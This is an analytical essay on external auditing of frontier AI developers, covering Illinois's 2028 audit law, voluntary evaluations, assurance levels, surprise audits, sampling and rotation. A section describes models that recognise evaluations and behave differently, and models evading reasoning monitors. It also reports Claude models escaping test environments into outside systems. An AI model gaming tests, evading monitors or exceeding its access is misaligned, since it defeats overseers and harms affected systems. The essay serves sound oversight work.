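The AI Act's notified bodies don't certify frontier models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, although they may assess high-risk systems built on these models. Small specialised organisations do most of the outside testing of the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private organisations, and public institutes in the United States and Britain also test models before release. The term "frontier auditor" covers bodies that evaluate a developer's models and bodies that audit its safety practices.

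In January 2026 these organisations worked on terms largely set by the developers. A developer decided whether to admit an evaluator, usually under a confidential contract, and could influence the scope, the timing and what the evaluator published. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Evaluators given access before launch rarely had more than a few weeks. Some developers updated the model during the tests, which invalidated earlier results, and they often refused to promise not to train on the evaluator's questions. Several contributors to the paper work for evaluators and would gain from more auditing, but they also have first-hand experience of these terms.

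A few developers were more open. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and read the unredacted version of a safety document so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

No US law in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor, but Illinois will from 1 January 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

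The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have access to people with expertise in frontier AI safety. It can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may forbid it from taking notes or making copies, and may require it to read the materials on the premises.

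The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

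The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), found no provision giving a state body an explicit right to the full report. The Act exempts any full reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might be able to demand it in a lawsuit.

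An unfavourable report doesn't keep a model off the market, so the auditor has less power than a notified body, which can withhold a certificate. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for skipping the audit or failing to follow the framework. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

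### The White House accord and other arrangements

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour
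- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

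The accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter criteria, but the accord does omit these details. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so the companies being audited may write the criteria for their own audits.

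In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate their models and reduce those risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how and calls for signatories to use independent external evaluators. They can skip this if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator.

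That second exception makes it important who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office proposed requirements to 19 expert organisations in July 2026, as part of a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office wants evaluators to be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, but it has not settled the details.

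The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft, has a subtitle under which the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organisations", which large developers would hire as their auditors, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state's own Act, provided that the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent.

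### Ratings for each mechanism

The ratings below use the same scale as the ratings for notified bodies. The Illinois ratings are forecasts based on the text of the law, and the ratings for voluntary evaluations mostly reflect practice in early 2026.

| Mechanism | Illinois audits | Voluntary evaluations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking documents instead of products | High | Low | Illinois auditors check compliance with a written framework, while evaluators test models |
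| Concealment by the developer | High | High | Neither can rule out withheld results or undisclosed models |
| Models that recognise tests | High | High | Illinois auditors will rely largely on test results too |
| Changes after the audit | High | High | Audits are yearly and evaluations mostly one-off, but developers update models often |
| Dependence on the developer | High | Medium | Developers choose and pay Illinois auditors; evaluators need access and sometimes money |
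| Auditors that advise their clients | Medium | Medium | Disclosure rules exist, but no clear ban |
| Weak supervision | High | High | Nobody licenses or inspects the auditors |
| Misjudged hazards | High | Medium | Developers set their own danger thresholds, but evaluators can often design their own tests |
| Little liability to injured people | Medium | Medium | Claims would depend on general law |

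Illinois audits get the worse ratings partly because they cover more. An evaluator that tests one model for two weeks and never examines the company's security or decision-making can't be misled about them, but it can't find problems in them either.

### Auditing a framework the developer wrote

The Illinois framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer's framework calls for extra safeguards once a model correctly answers 80 per cent of a set of questions about making a biological weapon, and its model scores 70 per cent. The auditor could accurately confirm that the developer ran the test, reported the score correctly and followed its framework, even if a model that scored 40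 per cent could already help someone kill thousands of people.

Boeing's engineers had similar influence when they rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, because everyone who came later worked from that rating. A frontier developer can also change its threshold when it becomes inconvenient. If its next model seems likely to score 85 per cent, the developer can raise the threshold to 90, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

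The Act also defines the hazard narrowly. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had got out of test environments and reached other systems. Incidents like these would probably fall below this threshold unless they pointed to a much larger danger. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer whose models regularly broke into small companies' computers.

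Auditing a company against its own framework still has some merit. Experts don't agree on what the thresholds should be, and a number that legislators fixed in 2026 might be useless by 2028. A public framework at least lets outsiders criticise a weak threshold before anyone gets hurt. The section of the Act that the auditor has to check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A thorough auditor could take this as a reason to investigate whether the developer's safety claims are true, as well as whether it followed its procedures.

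Whether the auditor can do so depends on what "materials" covers. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors access to the models, and a developer could argue that documents are enough. An auditor given only documents would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland's auditors, who read PIP's production records without analysing an implant.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels are one way to describe how much an audit could have found. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

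| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of several model versions with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
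| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial view of how the model works; samples of training logs; unredacted safety documents; staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring; internal communications on safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
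| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspection of the computing hardware; short-notice visits by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 helps most in catching honest mistakes. A level 1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, asks staff how they really make decisions, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. These checks might well have exposed a manufacturer like Arconic, which submitted a successful test and withheld a failed one. But a level 2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

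Level 3 adds a check much like comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, so an auditor can compare the work a developer's chips could have done with the work it declared. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, performs about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, enough to train a model at the Illinois threshold. If the records don't account for a month of the cluster's time, the auditor should ask what the cluster was doing. The method is technically difficult, though, and at lower levels auditors would probably have to rely on the company's own account of how it used its chips.

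Illinois law doesn't specify an audit level. Its right to necessary materials could support a level 2 audit, but a short level 1 audit might also satisfy the law, and it would cost the developer less and be less likely to find a problem. The paper predicted that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily and soon. Cost is a poor reason for the largest developers to stop at level 1, because an audit costing several million dollars a year would take around 1 per cent of revenue, or less, for any company the Illinois audit covers.

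An annual audit at any level can become misleading within weeks if the developer retrains the model or changes its safety filters. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. In Illinois, by contrast, a published report could stay on the developer's website until the next one, even if the models changed in between.

### When a model notices the test

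Even an honest developer may give an auditor misleading test results, because a model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model pursues aims its developers don't want. Developers report the same trend in their system cards, the documents that describe their own tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew about evaluations. In some tests it was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

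Volkswagen's diesel software recognised the official test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI developer can produce similar behaviour unintentionally while trying to make a model safer. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI evaluations. If training then rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well when it detects signs of a test.

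This makes the problem harder to investigate than the diesel fraud. There may be no email in which an engineer objects, and no employee who can tell the regulator what the company did. The threat of prosecution won't deter something that nobody intended. But the developer also needs to know how its model will really behave, so it has reason to help the auditor, whereas Volkswagen misled investigators for more than a year.

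An auditor could miss most of a model's misbehaviour if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. An auditor who runs 200 tests should then see about one failure instead of ten, and has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Running ten times as many tests would compensate for this, but if the model recognised every test, no number of them would reveal the misbehaviour.

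But a result isn't necessarily wrong just because the model identified the situation as a possible test. The model may behave the same way regardless. It may also identify real work for customers as a possible test just as often, in which case its behaviour in the test is a fair guide to its behaviour at work. Auditors need to measure the difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use, which requires records of real use that a developer may be reluctant to share for privacy reasons.

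A model can even behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents that Mascellino mentions, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after reaching the internet from an evaluation environment. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An auditor who only looks for models that behave better when they think they are being tested would miss this danger.

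Deeper access should help, because a level 2 auditor would look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and could read its written reasoning. Evaluators seldom saw this reasoning in January 2026, and the evidence that models can evade monitors suggests that reading it will not always be enough.

### Few developers and few auditors

The Illinois rule against payment by results removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but an auditor may still want to keep a contract that the developer can give to someone else next year. The Act doesn't require a developer to disclose which firms it approached or why it changed auditors. It also doesn't expressly stop a developer from dismissing an auditor who is about to deliver an unfavorable report and hiring another, so that only the second auditor's report exists. By contrast, publicly traded American companies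 must announce a change of financial auditor.

Losing one client would hurt a specialised auditor badly because there are few frontier developers. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15 per cent, and 11 to stay below 10 per cent. The accord has six signatories. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of business.

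An auditor can also have a conflict of interest if it sells the developer other services. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Some of that consulting meant Andersen was auditing work it had helped design. Illinois bans a "financial interest" between the developer and its auditor but doesn't say whether a consulting contract counts. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who carried out the audit, so readers would know about them unless the developer redacted that part.

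Conflicts of interest among individual auditors are likely, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares. Some of those companies are private, so former employees can't easily sell their shares. A strict ban on share ownership might leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would apply the ban to lead auditors and let other specialists contribute if they disclosed their holdings.

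Voluntary evaluators depend less on fees, but they need the developer's permission to do their most useful work. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer might not get early access to its next model. The evaluator can still buy ordinary access and publish what it finds, which is one reason to rate its dependence as medium. A developer also has less to gain from a lenient evaluator when no legal requirement depends on the result.

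### Trade secrets and security

Developers have serious reasons to restrict what auditors see. A competitor who obtained a model's parameters would get the result of a very expensive training run almost free. A criminal who obtained them could remove the model's safeguards. An auditor that works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law also protects parts of the training data, and export controls can bar foreign nationals from seeing certain technology.

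Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries have solved similar problems. Companies considering a merger let a small "clean team" read confidential files, and keep its members out of decisions where they could misuse what they learned. An AI auditor could work in the developer's offices or on a monitored computer, with legal penalties for leaks. Software could also let an auditor run tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only with small systems not in commercial use. The paper also argues that legitimate secrecy doesn't come close to explaining all the current gaps in public reporting.

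These replies support some of the Illinois restrictions. Requiring auditors to read sensitive files on the premises is a reasonable precaution, and an auditor doesn't need to take a model off-site to test it. The limit on notes is harder to defend, because an auditor who spends months on thousands of pages can't reliably remember which version of a test had which result. The developer could protect the notes from theft by keeping them in a locked room where the auditor could consult them.

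Security is also a weaker reason to hide findings from the state than from the public, because officials could read the full report under the same precautions as the auditor. A state agency might still leak the report or suffer a break-in, and developers may reasonably doubt that an emergency management agency can protect a detailed description of a model's weaknesses. But without the full report, the agency can't tell whether the developer removed a dangerous technical detail or an embarrassing conclusion. The Act could have required the auditor, who has seen everything, to confirm that each redaction was necessary. METR has done this voluntarily.

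### Nobody to inspect the auditor

Illinois doesn't license frontier auditors, and the Act gives no agency an express power to inspect their work or disqualify a bad one. Its penalties apply to developers. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the profession is new and has few of either. AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier evaluations, comes from a forum of evaluators. It requires disclosure of conflicts of interest and bars fees that depend on results, but it isn't binding on its own.

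The federal licensing proposal would fill part of this gap. But a licence would mean little if the licensing body lacked the staff to review audits, as the FAA lacked the staff to review the work of Boeing's unit. The body would also need records to review, and an auditor who wasn't allowed to take notes might have few to provide.

Employees could provide some of the missing information. The version of the Act that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. An engineer who knows that a developer left a failed test out of its documents may therefore have clearer protection when telling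 the attorney general than when answering the auditor's questions.

The same version creates no private right to sue over violations and leaves existing legal remedies in place. Someone harmed by a frontier model could still try an ordinary negligence claim against the auditor. They would first have to persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care, and then show what the auditor had overlooked, perhaps with no audit notes and only a redacted report.

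## Unannounced audits, random product samples and auditor rotation

A company can prepare for an audit if it knows when the auditors will come, which products they will test or how they usually work. Unannounced audits, random samples and auditor rotation make audits harder to predict. They cost little compared with redesigning a whole certification system, but each can fail in fairly simple ways.

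### The surprise audits that followed PIP

Unannounced audits are meant to catch companies that remove evidence of wrongdoing before an inspection, as PIP did. They don't help against a bad design, or against a fraud hidden so well that the company has nothing to remove.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) asked notified bodies for medical devices to visit each manufacturer without notice at least once every three years, and more often if the devices were high-risk or the manufacturer was under suspicion. At least two auditors should spend at least a day on site. They should pick a recently made device, preferably straight from the production line, trace its critical materials and compare it with the technical file. They should also examine two critical processes in detail, one likely to go wrong and one particularly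 important for safety. If a supplier did the important work, the auditors could visit the supplier instead.

The recommendation was less strict about testing. Auditors had to test the device only if the file review left its conformity in doubt. The manufacturer could run the test while they watched, using its own procedure once the notified body had validated it. Such testing might have achieved little at PIP, because mechanical tests did not reliably reveal the unapproved gel.

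The recommendation created no new legal duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the current law on medical devices, requires surprise audits, but only once every five years. The notified body must choose the dates at random and keep its plan secret. It must test samples from the factory, the market or both. If a sample differs from the approved design, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. For the riskiest devices, routine surveillance must also include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made, which would have exposed PIP in 2004.

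A notified body can weaken its surprise audits by making their timing predictable. If it makes exactly one visit in every five-year period, a company visited in the first year can guess that it won't be visited again for the next four. The body could instead give every manufacturer the same small chance of a visit each month, regardless of when the last one was, and add a visit whenever five years would otherwise pass without one. A company can also stall the auditors at reception while someone clears a room. The European Commission therefore advised notified bodies to reserve the right to end the contract if they lose unannounced access.

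### Do surprise audits find more?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the faults that Europe's unannounced audits found and its announced ones missed. In an open letter described by ZWP online (2026), associations of certifiers defend unannounced audits as an effective way to find faults under real production conditions. ZWP online also reports that TÜV Süd found about 62,000 faults, 65 per cent of them relevant to safety, in some 7,300 reviews of technical documentation. Because those faults were found in documentation reviews, the figures don't measure what unannounced audits add.

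Drug inspections provide better evidence. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration began inspecting drug factories in India with little or no notice, after years of announcing visits well in advance. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in 2019 that the share of inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60 per cent. The agency ended the trial in 2015. It had not randomly assigned factories to the two kinds of inspection, so some of the increase may have come from stricter inspectors or worse factories.

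In a randomised trial in Danish hospitals, by contrast, Lars Ehlers and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference in compliance between hospitals that accreditors warned before visiting and those they visited unannounced. Perhaps notice matters mainly when an organisation has something it can hide within a few days. A factory can shred records or move barrels in that time, but a hospital can't easily change how its wards work.

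People may also behave differently once inspectors arrive. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) studied unannounced accreditation visits to American hospitals. Of the patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. The difference is small, but it suggests that even on a surprise visit, inspectors see slightly better behaviour than usual.

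### Objections on cost and access

Manufacturers pay for these visits, as MedTech Intelligence pointed out in an article on the 2013 recommendation. They pay for at least two auditor-days every three years, plus travel and any devices destroyed in testing. This cost would matter little to a large manufacturer but might matter to a small one with expensive products.

Surprise visits are also harder to schedule because they have to be unpredictable, as Clinica (2013) noted. Auditors may arrive to find the production line idle, so the recommendation says manufacturers should tell the notified body when they won't be making the certified devices. Auditors may also need a visa, and asking the company for an invitation would warn it of the visit. The recommendation therefore says the company should sign an invitation in advance and leave the dates blank.

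The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that several medical-device rules are out of proportion to the risks and cause unnecessary costs. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025), the proposal would limit unannounced audits to "for-cause" audits, where the notified body has a specific reason for concern, and make routine audits less frequent. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal. The proposal had not become law by early December 2026.

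MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, supports the change. Its *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026) estimates that device makers will spend at least 50 per cent more over five years on maintaining and renewing certificates than under the old rules, and makers of diagnostic tests at least 70 per cent more. The association wants auditors to concentrate on companies with poor records. It also points out that reports of serious incidents have risen by more than 20 per cent and corrective actions by only 1 per cent. These figures may show that some reporting is wasteful, but they don't show whether surprise audits are wasteful too.

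Notified bodies, which earn fees from the audits, reply in Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026) that under the proposal, problems would come to light only after serious incidents or widespread complaints. Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026) would instead start every manufacturer at the strictest level of supervision and allow it to move to a medium level after three years without trouble and a reduced one after six. A serious incident, repeated faults or a credible tip from an employee could send it straight back to the strictest level.

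PIP is an awkward case for both plans. TÜV Rheinland's audits had gone well since 1997, so on audit results alone PIP could have reached the reduced level around late 2003, just as its purchases of the approved gel were falling sharply. TÜV Rheinland would have had no obvious cause for a surprise visit either. Some visits need to remain random because a successful fraud produces a clean record, though there is a good argument for visiting companies with bad records more often.

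### How many products to test

If a share p of all products is defective and an auditor tests n of them, picked at random, the chance of finding at least one defective product is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that a single product is sound. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n products in the sample are sound.

| Share defective | 5 samples | 10 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples | 300 samples |
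|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Small random samples work well for catching widespread fraud. PIP filled most of its implants with its own gel, so five implants picked at random would have had at least a 97 per cent chance of including one with that gel. Rare faults require far larger samples. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty product, an auditor needs a sample of roughly three divided by the fault rate, which is 300 if one product in 100 is faulty and 3,000 if one in 1,000 is. Few certifiers will cut open 3,000 implants, so auditing the production process is usually a better way to look for rare faults.

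The formula assumes that the test always detects defective products. If it misses half of them, the auditor should read the table as if only half as many products were defective. With 30 samples and 10 per cent of products defective, the chance of finding at least one then falls from 96 to 79 per cent. The samples must also come from different batches. If one batch in ten is entirely defective, an auditor who takes all 30 samples from a single batch has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault.

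Under the 2013 recommendation, bodies that assess a product's design should sample at least three types of device, or at least one type in every hundred at very large manufacturers. If a fault affects 5 per cent of a company's types, a random sample of three has about a 14 per cent chance of including an affected type.

### Why the samples should come from the market

The table is useless if the manufacturer picks the samples, because the manufacturer can make a few good products for the auditors or send the best of an uneven batch. Samples from the production line are harder to rig, but the company still knows that auditors are in the building. If auditors take a product from a shop, a warehouse or a hospital shelf, they get one that the company expected a customer to use. They can also find damage from transport and any changes made after the factory's final inspection.

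The EU applied this idea to vehicles after the Volkswagen scandal. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020, requires public authorities to test vehicles already on the market. Each country must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. A country with 2.8 million new registrations, roughly Germany's annual car sales, must therefore run at least 70. In larger countries, at least a fifth of the required tests must concern emissions. The European Commission can also test vehicles itself, including registered ones if their owners agree, and can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

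Volkswagen's software was in every car of the affected models, so testing one car of each model on the road would have been enough to detect it. Catching this kind of fraud therefore depends on how many models the authorities test. Suppose that 5 per cent of models cheat and that authorities run 70 tests on randomly chosen models. If a fifth of the tests cover emissions, those 14 tests have a 51 per cent chance of including at least one cheating model. If all 70 cover emissions, the chance is 97 per cent. Authorities can improve these odds by following up complaints and outside researchers' results, which they must consider under the regulation.

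Market samples have drawbacks too. Customers are already using the product by the time anyone tests it. With used cars, the manufacturer can blame a bad result on poor maintenance, so the testers need to know each car's history.

### Changing the auditor or the audit firm

An auditor who visits the same company for years may grow to like its staff and stop questioning things that looked odd the first time. Rotating auditors is meant to prevent this. It also gives them a reason to be careful, because a successor will soon go through the same files.

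Under the European Parliament and Council's medical-device regulation, a lead auditor generally may not take part in audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years, and notified bodies must rotate the other team members at suitable intervals. But the manufacturer can stay with the same notified body indefinitely. PIP was with TÜV Rheinland for more than 12 years.

Financial auditing has tried both kinds of rotation. Changing the partner in charge seems to help a little. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that Chinese auditors demanded corrections to companies' accounts before publication more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. In the United States, Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans (2017) found that new partners uncovered more existing errors, though companies made new ones about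 as often as before. But Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021), using confidential data from the American audit regulator, found little benefit from a fresh look and no decline in quality during a partner's five-year term.

Replacing the whole firm ought to achieve more, because it also ends the firm's hope of keeping the client indefinitely. EU law generally makes listed companies and banks change their audit firm after ten years, although countries can allow up to 20 if the company puts the work out to tender. In Italy, where firm rotation has been compulsory for decades, Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new audit firms worked about 17 per cent more hours in their first year than would otherwise be expected, for lower fees. The audited accounts were nevertheless less reliable in the first three years than later. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that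 fraudulent accounts in the United States were also more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client. Some companies may have changed auditors because they were planning a fraud, but the new auditors' inexperience with the client is plausibly part of the explanation.

A new audit firm has to learn how the company's systems work, which records matter and whom to ask. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed audit firms in 2003, nearly all the largest ones expected a first-year audit under compulsory rotation to cost at least 20 per cent more than later audits. The firms opposed the rule, but the Italian figures suggest that their estimate was not far wrong.

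Companies can also get around firm rotation. In 1999 Italy's rotation rule forced the food company Parmalat to replace Grant Thornton with Deloitte as its main auditor. Grant Thornton stayed on at some subsidiaries, including Bonlat in the Cayman Islands, which claimed to have almost €4 billion in a bank account that did not exist. The fraud lasted until December 2003. Even when rotation works as intended, it regularly lets the company pick a more lenient firm, unless someone else chooses the auditor.

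On this evidence, a certifier should rotate individual auditors, which causes little disruption because their colleagues and records remain at the certifier. Compulsory rotation of firms is harder to justify, particularly where certifiers are scarce.

### Applying the three safeguards to AI

An AI auditor has to sample a model's versions and answers, because developers change versions often and even a single version gives different answers to different requests. The auditor doesn't need to collect many copies of one version, since they are all identical.

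| Check | What the auditor needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the deployed model with the assessed one | The model's files, or saved answers from the assessed version | The developer sends the auditor's requests to a different version |
| Tests drawn from real use | A random sample of users' requests, with personal details protected | The developer filters the sample |
| Queries without notice | Ordinary customer accounts | The developer recognises the accounts |
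| Visits without notice | A contractual right to see staff, servers and logs at once | Staff delay the auditor or keep records elsewhere |
| Tests the developer hasn't seen | Private questions and somewhere secure to run them | The developer stores the questions and trains on them |

### Is the deployed model the one that was assessed?

An AI developer can submit an unrepresentative sample, as Arconic did with its cladding. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model came second on LMArena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, and the public version later ranked far lower. Meta had mentioned the difference in its announcement, but anyone who saw only the ranking would have been misled.

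An auditor with access to the developer's servers can compare the digital fingerprints of the assessed version and the public one. The fingerprint must also cover the safety filters and standing instructions around the model, because changes to these can alter its behaviour even if the model stays the same. An auditor without such access can send the same requests to both versions and test whether the answers differ by more than chance. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) did this with 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match the originals. Their method needs only about ten answers per question, but they could run the original models because Meta had published them. With a secret model, the auditor would have to save a large set of answers during the assessment.

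A mismatch means that the old assessment no longer clearly applies. It doesn't prove that the new version is worse, since most updates are presumably harmless and a compressed model may be just as safe as the original.

Yearly checks are too rare for products that can change within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not stopped the update, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. An auditor who checked the service on 12 random days a year would have had about a 9 per cent chance of seeing a version in use for only three days. An automatic daily check would have encountered that version, but would have detected the flattery only if someone had included a test for it.

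Brundage and colleagues recommend different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, in depth. They would carry out extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings. This makes more sense than a fixed annual visit, but it requires permanent access, which a developer is less likely to grant than access for a two-week test.

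### Sampling what people actually ask

Auditors who write their own tests may not think of everything real users do, such as writing in dialect, pasting in half a contract, or returning to the same subject for months. To test a model on such requests, an auditor could draw a random sample of them from the service's records and rerun it on the version under assessment.

The sampling table also applies to an AI model's answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Sending that many requests is much easier than testing that many implants, because a program can do it overnight. Judging 30,000 answers is harder, so another model would probably have to do most of the sorting, and the auditor would have to check how often it missed a dangerous answer. The effort can be worthwhile even for such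 a rare fault, because a service that handles a billion requests a day would give 100,000 dangerous answers a day.

Privacy is the main obstacle to random sampling. Users may have typed in medical details or trade secrets, so the developer will want to remove some records first. It could then also remove records that make it look bad. It would be safer for the auditor to choose the records by random number and analyse them on the developer's premises, using software that hides names and counts everything withheld. If the developer withheld 2 per cent of the sample one year and 20 per cent the next, the auditor could ask why.

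### Surprise queries and unseen tests

The simplest surprise audit of an AI service is to open an ordinary account and use it. The auditor can do this every day without an invitation or a visa. But a developer that recognised the account could give it a more careful model, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less during laboratory tests. The auditor should therefore spread the tests over many accounts, preferably in other people's names, and compare the answers with those that regular customers receive. Even then, surprise queries don't help if the model itself recognises a test. A developer's terms of use may also forbid some of these tests or let it close the accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established good practice.

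Besides visiting an AI company's office unannounced, an auditor could demand specific records without warning, such as the log of everyone who had access to the model last Tuesday or the approval for that week's update. An honest company should be able to produce these within hours, so a dishonest one would have to forge them quickly and keep them consistent with its other logs.

Another reason to keep tests secret is that a model may do well on a published test because its training data included the answers. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which is a rough measure of how much the public test had overstated their ability. The leading models' scores dropped very little.

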